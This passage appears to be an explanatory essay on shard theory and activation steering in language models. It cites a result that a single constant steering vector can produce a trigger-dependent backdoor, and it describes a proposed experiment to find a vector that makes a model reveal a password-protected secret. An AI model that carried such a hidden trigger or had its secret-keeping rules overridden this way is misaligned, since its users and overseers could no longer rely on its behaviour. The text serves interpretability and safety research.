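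Of the features of shard theory, steering seems most likely to help explain context-dependent behaviour, but a later result complicates this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines models that learn a narrow task through fine-tuning and then apply what they learned far more widely. The difference between the original and the fine-tuned model often amounts to a single steering vector. In one experiment, a vector that was the same for every input could produce even a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

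In the refusal example, adding 2 to every request changed the model's answer only for the doubtful one, because that request was already close to the threshold. A constant push can therefore look like a tendency that switches on in certain contexts. Finding that a vector affects a model in some contexts and not others is not enough to identify a shard, because the contexts may differ only in how close they are to a threshold.

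Tristan Hume proposed a test that would come closer to changing a model's motive than to changing its topic. Researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless the user gives a password, check that it does, and then look for a vector that makes it reveal the secret in many different situations. In 2023 Turner thought there was a 65% chance that a competent team could find such a vector within eight months. Success would show that a vector can override a rule the model otherwise follows, but the linear account also allows this.

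A test of shard theory would have to vary the reward. Experimenters could train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for refusing requests about medicine and the second for refusing requests about weapons, and then compute a refusal vector for each. The theory suggests that each vector would have its strongest effect on the kind of request its copy was rewarded for refusing. If the copies instead learned only a general refusal direction, the two vectors should be largely interchangeable.
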